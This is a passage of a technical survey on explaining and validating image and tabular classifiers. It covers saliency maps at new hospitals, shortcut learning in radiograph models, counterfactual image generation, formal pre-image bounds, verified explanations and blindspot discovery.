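LIME might instead show that asking for a larger loan would raise her estimated chance of repaying. If a larger loan should never do that, some of the model's estimates for applications like hers are wrong. The refusal can still be right. With a threshold of 0.8, the model might estimate 0.60 for a loan of €10,000 and 0.62 for €11,000, when the true values are 0.61 and 0.59. The estimates are in the wrong order, but the true values are both well below the threshold.

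Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and anchors, combined with correct expectations of this kind, can show that some similar applicant has been misjudged, whereas LIME can show only that some nearby estimate is inaccurate. Most models make errors somewhere near any given applicant, so neither finding is enough to overturn her refusal. The expectations may also be wrong, since a lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

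They propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. If the lender trained 100 models, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 40 approved the loan while 60 refused it, at least 40 of them would be wrong, whichever decision is correct. This would show that the decision depended heavily on arbitrary choices, though it wouldn't prove that the refusal was a mistake.

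The applicant could also show that the lender has incorrect data about her, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name, and that the model would approve her with the correct data. Huang and Grote likewise consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect such errors. Finally, she could offer relevant information that the model did not use.

European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scoring. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the law arguably already entitles people to these kinds of evidence, and an explanation from a standard method does not satisfy it.

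Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants query the model a limited number of times with changes they choose. If gender is one of the model's inputs, an applicant could change only that and see whether the decision changes, even if the lender's explanation mentioned only income. The test would miss a model that has no gender input but uses something correlated with gender instead.

However many queries an applicant makes about her own application, she would not learn from them whether the lender wrongly refuses more women than men. Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners should generally test decisions directly rather than rely on explanations of them. To answer this question, examiners would need the decisions for many applicants and some way to estimate which of the refused applicants would have repaid, because the lender never observes this.

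## Generalisation: explanations at a new hospital or in a new population

Classifiers are often used on a different population from the one they were tested on. A hospital may buy a network developed elsewhere, replace its X-ray machines, or start admitting older patients. Each of these causes a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The 3/n limit on the failure rate holds only for the population the sample came from, so after a shift the hospital needs other evidence that the classifier still works.

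### Equally accurate networks that part ways

The four-pixel classifier f and its simpler counterpart g give the same output on every test image, so a developer who selects models by test accuracy could end up with either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) say in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. Which one it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed that sets the network's initial weights.

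A more familiar explanation for failures after a shift is that using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a network that uses the ink is more accurate on such photographs than one that ignores it. If this were the only problem, every network trained on those photographs should have the same fault. When the training procedure is underspecified, the fault varies between training runs because the data contain too few cases that distinguish good features from bad ones.

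D'Amour and his colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary validation photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Sampling error on 50,000 photographs would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

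A similar pattern appeared in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease and differ only in the random starting point of their final training stage. Performance varied more between the networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that equally accurate networks can receive noticeably different maps, especially if they started from different initial weights. An examiner can't tell from such a difference which network will cope better with pixelated images. Networks with similar maps can also behave differently, as f and g do.

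### Maps as a warning at a new hospital

A new hospital can compute a saliency map for each of its own radiographs and treat a strange-looking map as a warning that the network may be wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether such warnings work. This approach gives maps a better chance of being useful than inferring the network's behaviour from maps of another hospital's images, because it runs the network on the new inputs.

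The researchers trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14, a collection of chest radiographs from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, each network classified up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, as present or absent, for a total of 303,768 classifications per network.

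A network flags a finding when its score exceeds a threshold that the researchers set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The thresholds transferred badly. At Stanford, the convolutional network flagged only one of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs, although it still tended to score those cases higher than the others.

To measure how sensible a map looks, Chapagai and his co-authors defined its anatomical enrichment:

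E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

Another network outlines the lungs and heart, and the chest region consists of them and a small margin around them. If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. A map that spreads its attribution evenly has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently, so the same share of attribution can reflect different degrees of concentration in the chest region.

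The researchers specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence makes errors at a new hospital easier to detect.

They also compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' judgement on 520 findings from Stanford. The map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

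The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network in like-for-like comparisons. Maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital could therefore notice that its maps differ from NIH's, but it could not conclude from the shift that the decisions had become less reliable.

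For the other two hypotheses, the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and the threshold. For the third hypothesis, they used half of the NIH test patients to fit a formula that predicts whether a decision is correct from the confidence and how much the output changes when the radiograph is mirrored. They then fitted a second version that also uses enrichment. The last column of the table gives the difference in AUC between the two versions.

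| Network | Site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

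Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but better than enrichment did in every row. Enrichment alone clearly predicted errors only for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Adding enrichment to the formula never helped noticeably, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

The structure of the convolutional network explains part of this result. Its last step averages a grid of features over the image and computes each finding's score as a weighted sum of the averages. If M(u, v) is the Grad-CAM value at position (u, v) before the method removes negative values, and the grid has N positions, then apart from a constant factor

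Σ M(u, v) = N × (score − constant).

The map spreads the score over the image and adds only the location of the evidence. For flagged findings, this location was almost unrelated to the network's confidence. Enrichment therefore contained new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was correct. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map highlights the chest just as the map of a real case does.

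### A check that reversed between hospitals

At NIH, when two of the convolutional network's flags were equally confident, the one with the more concentrated map was slightly more likely to be wrong. The formula fitted there therefore gave concentration a negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and the formula fitted to local data gave concentration a weight of +0.348. Because the NIH formula had the wrong sign for Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUC there from 0.669 to 0.646. On smaller samples, enrichment computed from LIME and SHAP maps was also uninformative or slightly misleading at NIH but informative in Hanoi.

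Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from differences in which findings the network flagged and how often each was wrong. Suppose, for example, that maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.9 and maps for another finding, infiltration, always have 1.4, close to the medians at NIH. At hospital A, 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the infiltration flags are correct. At hospital B, the figures are 70% and 20%. Flags with more concentrated maps are then less likely to be correct at A and more likely to be correct at B, although enrichment cannot separate correct from wrong flags for either finding at either hospital. The real data look rather like this, because the median AUC of enrichment for a single finding was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

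Labels may also play a part. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some flags that count as false alarms are probably correct. The Hanoi labels are the consensus of five radiologists.

"Reversal" slightly overstates the contrast. Enrichment alone was indistinguishable from guessing at NIH, so the change was from practically no relation to a moderate one. But the weak relation at NIH was enough to give the formula a sign that did harm elsewhere. A hospital that adopts a check calibrated at another site cannot know whether a sensible-looking map should raise or lower its trust in a flag without reliable diagnoses for patients of its own.

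With such patients, it could also measure the network's error rate directly and adjust the thresholds, as the researchers recommend. When they refitted the formula at each site, enrichment still did not improve detection of wrong flags, and the results ruled out AUC gains above 0.024. It did improve detection of missed findings for both networks at Stanford and for the convolutional network in Hanoi, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052.

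Confidence was more useful than map concentration for identifying which flags were likely to be correct. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Among the half of the flags with the highest confidence, 42.1% were wrong, compared with 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated maps.

The study tested only one way of summarising a map, and no doctors took part. Enrichment counts every part of the chest as equally plausible, whereas a radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung.

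Comparing saliency maps with regions drawn by experts gives some idea of whether a finer measure would do better. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia on radiographs taken either front to back or back to front. The view was a misleading cue, because 90% of the pneumonia images in the training set came from one view and 90% of those in the test set came from the other. They trained some of the networks using boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease. The table gives each network's AUC for detecting pneumonia and the overlap between its gradient maps and the boxes, where 1 is a perfect match.

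| Training method | AUC on the reversed test set | Overlap with experts' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalise gradients outside the box | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalise changes in activations when the surroundings are scrambled | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The standard network did far worse than guessing because it had learned the view. The method with the best maps only matched guessing, while the method with the best AUC had slightly worse maps than the standard network. In a similar experiment on enlarged hearts, both methods improved the maps and the AUC, but training on images with scrambled surroundings gave the highest AUC without clearly improving the maps. Viviano and his co-authors caution that their samples were small and their shifts large.

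### COVID-19 models that used the markers

Maps have been better at exposing a fault that many images share. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks built like several published COVID-19 detectors. The COVID-19-positive training images came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and the negative ones came from the NIH collection. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

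The researchers used a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here the training images without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side on a radiograph. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. Other maps highlighted arrows, image edges or the outline of the heart.

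DeGrave and his co-authors then tested whether the markers mattered by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on patients from Spain, confirming that they depended on their data sources. Networks trained on the Spanish images had a similar problem, even though both the positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models did not generalise better.

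The markers, like the source tag on the horse photographs, were visible in the known examples. The researchers could tell that the markers were spurious because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

A second experiment shows that what a map reveals depends on which image is explained. The shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. The map for one negative image did not highlight the shoulders. When the researchers moved them to the top corners, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about 700, and the new map highlighted them. The original map did not indicate that this change would matter, though maps of positive images did.

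DeGrave and his co-authors conclude that developers should have to explain their models before hospitals use them, while Chapagai and his co-authors advise hospitals to monitor confidence instead of maps. These recommendations are compatible because they concern different tasks. Developers can find a feature that a network uses in hundreds of images by looking through many maps, and then test it by editing images. That does not make a single map a reliable sign that one patient's diagnosis is wrong.

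### A feature that tracks the label everywhere

Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. Both of their datasets also had the same difference in positioning between patients with and without COVID-19. Some of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore have come from shortcuts.

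Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, take this possibility to its limit. They imagine one model that recognises a disease and another that recognises only how the patient is positioned. In every population available for testing, sick patients are positioned one way and healthy patients another. The argument then goes as follows:

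1. The two models make the same predictions for every available patient.
2. A validation result depends only on the predictions and the true diagnoses.
3. Every validation result is therefore the same for both models.

Testing at more hospitals does not help, because by assumption positioning matches disease at all of them. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would expose the second model's failure, but no such patient is available. This is an extreme form of what D'Amour and colleagues describe as a lack of positivity, which means that some combinations of features have no chance of appearing in the data.

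The argument is valid, but it concerns validation results, and models with the same predictions can have different maps. A map of the second model might highlight the shoulders, which a radiologist would know are not a sign of the disease. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can accurately show such reliance, but they argue that the map doesn't show that the reliance is spurious, so judging this requires knowledge of the disease. Radiologists have that knowledge about pneumonia, but the paper is mainly concerned with scientists who lack it because they are using a model to discover an unknown sign of a disease.

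Maps may also fail to distinguish the two models when the shortcut and the disease affect the same part of the image. For example, the direction of the X-ray beam changes how large the heart looks.

### Finding or making the deciding patients

The argument also requires disease and positioning to agree in every available patient. Suppose instead that they agree in 95% of patients. A hospital tests 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and 25 in each group are positioned like the other group. The model that uses positioning gets 950 patients right. If the model that recognises the disease makes random mistakes in 5% of cases, it also gets 950 right, and the two would look equally good at any number of similar hospitals.

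The hospital can tell the two models apart using patients already in the data, provided someone has recorded their positioning. If it selects 25 patients from each of the four combinations of disease and positioning, the first model gets 50% right and the second about 95%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses balanced test sets of this kind, along with inverted ones in which 95% of the images have combinations that were rare in training.

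In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a network that detects hip fractures. They matched patients without a fracture to patients with one on more and more variables, and measured the network's AUC after each round of matching.

| Patients with and without a fracture matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
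| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

When all the variables were matched, the network did no better than guessing, so most of its apparent skill came from recognising which patients and circumstances go with fractures. Another research group's fracture detector kept an AUC of 0.99 in the same kind of test, although fewer variables were available for matching. The method can therefore distinguish a network that depends on such shortcuts from one that does not, if the examiner has a record of the right variable.

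It is also hard to show that the deciding patients never occur. If none appears among 3,000 random patients, their rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule, and an archive of 100,000 radiographs could contain about 100 of them.

If the archive contains none, a hospital with a different routine may help. Oh and Jin suggest a ward that images every patient, sick or healthy, in the same position. The Hanoi collection comes close for one feature. All of its radiographs were taken from back to front, so the direction of the beam cannot indicate the diagnosis. The convolutional network's average AUC on ten findings was higher there (0.893) than at NIH (0.829). This suggests the network did not depend mainly on the view, though better labels could also explain the rise. Other aspects of positioning could still vary with disease in Hanoi.

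Researchers can also plan data collection so that the features a classifier might use do not always occur together. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. This removes a perfect link between hospital and diagnosis, but it does not help if all the hospitals position their sick patients in the same way.

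The remaining option is to edit images. A laterality marker is easy to swap because it is small and separate from the lungs. Changing the position of a whole body requires a generative model, which may also change signs of disease. When DeGrave and his co-authors trained a network to turn negative images into positive ones, it altered both the lungs and the markers, since both distinguished the two groups. A generator trained only on data in which disease and positioning always go together has no examples from which to learn to tell them apart.

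Recent editing tools are designed to control each feature separately. *RoentMod* (2025) modifies real chest radiographs, and tests with its images suggested that leading diagnostic models may use shortcuts. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues generate versions of a radiograph with a different view, sex, age or disease status. They report that these images can be used to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

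When their method changed the view, a separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of the images, but another that checked for fluid around the lungs agreed with the patient's original status in only 72.6%. That classifier's own errors may explain some of the disagreement, and three other methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2%. Still, if a diagnostic network changes its answer on such an image, the examiner cannot be sure that the change of view was the reason.

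In some cases, the disease causes the feature. Patients who are too breathless to stand have their radiographs taken in bed, so severe illness and this position occur together at almost any hospital. A network that relies on the position stays accurate as long as they do, but its output can still mislead a doctor who already knows that the patient is bedridden and counts the same fact twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining their network's output with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the images and the facts together.

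## Methods that search for inputs beyond the known examples

An examiner can search for a revealing image instead of waiting for one to turn up. Feature synthesis constructs an input that produces a chosen output. Sampling methods draw many such inputs from a model of realistic images. Formal methods prove statements about every input in a region. A fourth approach searches only labelled data, looking for groups of failures that nobody has named.

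The four-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 30 · max(0, x₄ − 0.9) is a convenient test for all of these methods because its fault appears only when the fourth pixel is brighter than 0.9, and that pixel is never brighter than 0.5 in the test images.

### Feature synthesis

The basic method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. It looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λR(x),

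where f is the score of a chosen class, R is a regulariser (a penalty for images with some unwanted property) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search starts from noise or plain grey and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction of the gradient. A saliency map displays the gradient at one known image, whereas this search follows it to new ones.

Suppose the search on the four-pixel classifier starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) without a regulariser. The gradient there is (1, −1, 0, 0), so the search ends at (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) with a score of 1. It never changes the fourth pixel, although (1, 0, 0.5, 1) scores 4. If the search starts from a random image instead, the fourth pixel has a one-in-ten chance of starting above 0.9, in which case the search raises it to 1.

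A regulariser can make the search miss the fault. Suppose the fourth pixel averages 0.25 in the test images, and the examiner adds the penalty 10(x₄ − 0.25)² to keep the results realistic. The image (1, 0, 0.5, 1) now has a value of 4 − 5.6 = −1.6, while (1, 0, 0.5, 0.25) has a value of 1. An examiner who keeps only the best results would discard the first image, which is the one that shows the fault.

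A search over photographs must restrict the images it considers, because the highest-scoring images often look like noise to people. The tools that Casper and colleagues tested on planted trojans restrict the search in different ways, and each restriction makes some features harder to find.

| Tool | What it adjusts | What restricts the result | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A pattern and the area it covers | Penalties on size and strength | Large or complex triggers |
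| Feature visualisation | A whole image | The way the software encodes the image | Triggers that score lower than the class's usual features |
| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a patch | Smoothness; random photographs, positions and distortions | Fine textures; features that work in only one position |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | The numbers an image generator turns into a patch | The generator | Anything the generator cannot draw |
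| SNAFUE | The choice among real image patches | The collection of patches | Features missing from the collection |

For example, a patch that has to work in random positions is a poor way to find the source tag in the horse photographs, because the tag always appeared in the lower left corner.

Casper and his co-authors give three reasons why synthetic features can mislead even when they work. People often find the features hard to describe. A patch may look like a familiar object but affect the network through a hidden pattern in its pixels. Failures in use often come from unusual natural features or combinations of them, which is why the researchers developed SNAFUE.

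The work required depends on how much the examiner already suspects. At the trojan benchmark's rate of 100 pictures per search, covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take 100,000 pictures per tool, and someone would have to look at the best of them.

### Prototypes and diffusion counterfactuals

Synthetic images are often criticised for putting a network into internal states that no natural image produces. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) address this in *Prototype Generation*, which synthesises a typical input for a class without a dataset. They compared the network's activations on these prototypes and on natural images and found them similar. They also used the prototypes to identify spurious correlations that test-set accuracy does not reveal. Similar activations are a good sign that a prototype represents the network's ordinary way of recognising the class. However, a rare trigger may well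 work through unusual activations, and it would then count as an artefact by this standard.

Diffusion counterfactuals start from a real photograph. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. The software adds noise to the photograph, then uses the model to remove it. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards a different label, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The result usually looks like a plausible photograph, but producing each one requires running a large model many times.

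The generator's training data makes the counterfactuals realistic, but it also limits what the method can find. For the four-pixel image (0, 1, 0, 0.5), the smallest change that produces a positive label is to brighten the fourth pixel. A generator trained only on the test images would never do that and would change the first two pixels instead. The examiner would see a realistic counterfactual but learn nothing from it about the fourth pixel.

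### Sampling inputs by the classifier's output

Feature synthesis looks for extreme inputs. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, look for likely ones, using a method that samples realistic images to which a classifier assigns a chosen level of confidence. It works as follows:

1. The examiner chooses a distribution of images. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, a program places objects at random and renders the scene. For photographs of clothes or handwritten digits, a trained generator G turns a random list of numbers z into an image G(z).
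2. The examiner chooses a target confidence, such as 100% for "the scene contains one sphere".
3. The method widens the target. Images with exactly this confidence may have a total probability of zero, so a random search would never land on one. The method therefore gives each z a weight proportional to

   p(z) · exp( −(c(G(z)) − 1)² / 2σ² ),

   where p(z) is the probability of z under the chosen distribution, c is the classifier's confidence and σ is 0.05.
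4. A random walk visits values of z in proportion to these weights, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step it proposes a small change, such as moving an object, and compares the weights before and after.

Suppose two scenes are equally likely under the distribution, and the classifier's confidence is 0.8 for one and 0.9 for the other. Their weights differ by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. In the simplest version of the walk, a proposed move from the 0.8 scene to the 0.9 scene always succeeds, while a proposed move back succeeds about once in 400 attempts. The walk therefore tends to move towards the target while staying among likely scenes.

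Booth and her co-authors looked for mistakes by removing the target object from the distribution of scenes. In one scene with only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was one sphere. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder, and the confidence fell to 0.1% when the researchers removed it. Attribution was useful here because the search had already found an image that the classifier got wrong.

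Bayes-TrEx also generated scenes in which the classifier confidently but falsely reported two cylinders, an error that none of the 15,000 CLEVR test images produced. Mislabelled images also made the MNIST test set a less reliable source of failures. Of the 84 test images counted as high-confidence errors by the digit classifier, 60 had incorrect labels.

Each CLEVR step took 3.75 seconds, so the usual 500 steps took about half an hour per target. The method works only when z is a fairly short list of numbers, which rules out many generators of detailed photographs.

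The search results also depend on the generator. With a generator that produces slightly blurry digits, the researchers found many images on which the classifier was undecided between two classes. With one that produces sharper digits, they rarely found such images. To rule out a fault in the search, they trained a second classifier to be undecided on every digit, and the search then succeeded with the sharper generator too. The original classifier was evidently undecided mainly about blurry images, so someone using only one generator would have got a one-sided view of its behaviour.

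The four-pixel classifier shows the same dependence. If the examiner draws images uniformly from all possible images and keeps those with a positive label, about 8% of the kept images have a second pixel brighter than the first. A sample of 36 kept images has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the examiner instead draws from the distribution of the test images, no sample of any size contains one.

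### Bounding the pre-image

Formal methods can describe all the inputs that get a label without sampling any of them. *PREMAP* (2024) defines the restricted pre-image as the set of inputs in a chosen region whose outputs lie in a chosen set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) points out that computing this set exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

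Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, enclose a label's pre-image, the set of inputs that get that label, between two simpler sets. The inner set provably contains only inputs that get the label, and the outer set provably contains all of them.

The method replaces each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it. In the four-pixel classifier, x₄ − 0.9 ranges from −0.9 to 0.1. Over this range, max(0, x₄ − 0.9) is never below 0 and never above 0.1x₄, the line that joins its values at the two ends. It follows that

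x₁ − x₂ ≤ f(x) ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 3x₄.

Every image with x₁ > x₂ is therefore positive, which gives an inner set containing 50% of all possible images. Every positive image satisfies x₁ − x₂ + 3x₄ > 0, which gives an outer set containing 94.4%. The true share of positive images is 54.4%.

To tighten the bounds, the method splits the region at the point where a unit switches on. One split is enough here. The score is exactly x₁ − x₂ where x₄ is at most 0.9, and exactly x₁ − x₂ + 30x₄ − 27 elsewhere. Both sets now equal the pre-image, including the part where the fourth pixel outweighs the others. The calculation used the network's formula and no images.

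An examiner who stopped too early would still miss the fault. Björklund and his co-authors usually stop when the inner set covers 90% of the pre-image. The first inner set covers 50/54.4, or 92%, so the program would stop before the split and return the condition x₁ > x₂, which is the pre-image of the simpler classifier g. The examiner could tell from the outer set that something was missing, because it is 73% larger than the pre-image, against a usual limit of 10%.

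Björklund and colleagues' program PREMAP2 computed inner sets for a convolutional network on traffic signs. Within ten minutes, 70% of these sets reached the 90% target, compared with 36% for the original PREMAP. However, the sets describe only what could appear in a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, with the rest of the 32 by 32 photograph unchanged.

The researchers also used this to make a kind of attribution map. They moved a 4 by 4 patch across a picture and estimated, for each position, what share of all possible patch contents would keep the label. Each value therefore summarises many images that nobody has seen. In a test where only one quarter of the picture mattered, the highlighted pixels were always in that quarter. However, for about a fifth of the pictures, the method found no patch that changed the label.

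For very small networks, the bounds can cover the whole input space. One network used five personal characteristics to predict whether someone had a high income. Its training data did not include sex, but the bounds showed that it predicted a high income for at least 67% of men and at most 53% of women in an assumed population. The computation took about half a minute. The percentages come from sampling within the proven sets, and they varied by 1 to 3 points between runs.

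### Proving which pixels settle the label

A logic-based explanation is for a single image but includes a proof about other images. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is equivalent to an anchor that has been proven to have no exceptions.

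Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual procedure. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. After each attempt, a program called a verifier either proves that the label cannot change or finds a counterexample. For the four-pixel test image (0, 1, 0, 0), which has a negative label, the steps are:

1. Free x₁. The score is x₁ − 1, which is never above 0, so x₁ can stay free.
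2. Free x₂ as well. The image (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, so x₂ has to stay fixed.
3. Free x₃. It has no effect, so it can stay free.
4. Free x₄. The image (0, 1, 0, 1) scores 2, so x₄ has to stay fixed.

Together, x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 0 guarantee a negative label, so the procedure returns them as the explanation. If it went through the pixels in reverse order, it would return x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0 instead, but every valid explanation of this image includes the fourth pixel. For the simpler classifier g, x₂ = 1 alone guarantees a negative label. A logic-based explanation of an ordinary test image can therefore reveal the hidden term when the usual attribution maps of the same image do not.

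An explanation of a positive image would not have revealed the fourth pixel's effect. For (1, 0, 0.5, 0), the explanation for both classifiers is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, because brightening the fourth pixel can only raise the score. The proof establishes that these two values are enough to keep the label, but it doesn't identify other pixel values that would also produce it.

The verifier also checks combinations of changes. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that two features can each be irrelevant alone but decide the label together. This is true of the third and fourth pixels of (0, 1, 0.5, 0) in the variant whose hidden term requires x₄ to exceed x₃ by more than 0.9. The procedure detects this because x₃ can still vary when it tests x₄.

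Sampling-based methods offer no such guarantee. Bassan and colleagues checked the features chosen by heuristic methods and found that in most cases those features were not enough to determine the label.

Letting the free pixels take any value takes a lot of computation, so most recent work lets them change by at most some limit ε. For images of digits, Boumazouza and colleagues use 0.05, and De Palma and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use up to 0.25. In the four-pixel case, a limit of 0.25 keeps the fourth pixel of every test image at or below 0.75, so the hidden term stays at zero and f and g again get the same explanations. The proof is still correct, but it covers only images within ε of a known one.

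### How large a network proofs can handle

The procedure needs roughly one verifier query per feature, and each query is NP-hard, so the time per query can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the smallest possible explanation takes an exponential number of queries in the worst case, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026).

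Additive networks, in which features do not interact, are an exception because the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and her colleagues prove that this advantage disappears in general once features interact, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of them. They recover it by using a stricter condition, at the risk of including more features than necessary, or by limiting how much the interactions overlap.

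The table gives some of the sizes that researchers handled in 2025 and 2026. Larger networks generally come with smaller regions.

| Work | Network | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | 2 inputs, two layers of 200 units | Whole input region | Inner and outer sets in 10 seconds |
| Björklund and colleagues | Convolutional, 4 layers | Contents of a small patch | 70% of inner sets within 10 minutes |
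| Boumazouza and colleagues | Convolutional, traffic signs | Pixel changes up to 0.01 | 322 pixels fixed, in 7 seconds |
| De Palma and Urban | Convolutional, 7 layers, 230,000 ReLU units | Pixel changes up to 0.25 | 457 pixels fixed, in 74 minutes |

The last result is an average over three 784-pixel images of digits. The verifier found a change that altered the label for 207 of the 457 pixels. It ran out of time on the other 249, so they may not matter. The older definition of such explanations includes all unresolved pixels without distinguishing them. Under that definition, explanations for the same network took about four hours per digit and seven hours per small colour photograph, and the verifier found no label-changing example for any pixel. An explanation that covers most of an image may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier more than the behaviour of the classifier.

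*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports explanations often orders of magnitude better than an earlier tool's, but leaves convolutional networks to future work.

The annual verification competition gives an idea of what researchers attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a photograph classifier with 138 million weights, for which the tools had six hours to settle 18 questions. The competition's vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. They classify only about 60% of small colour photographs correctly, and the questions about them concern changes of a single brightness level per pixel.

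### Finding groups of failures in labelled data

Some failures are already in the examiner's data, but nobody has noticed what they have in common. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a set of images that share a concept people can recognise and on which the classifier does much worse than on other images. Methods for finding blindspots need labelled images, but the examiner doesn't have to name the concept in advance.

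For each image in a class, PlaneSpot records the network's activations just before the final scores. It compresses these activations to two numbers, adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third, and groups images whose three numbers are close. It then ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, from highest to lowest. A person looks through each group for a common feature.

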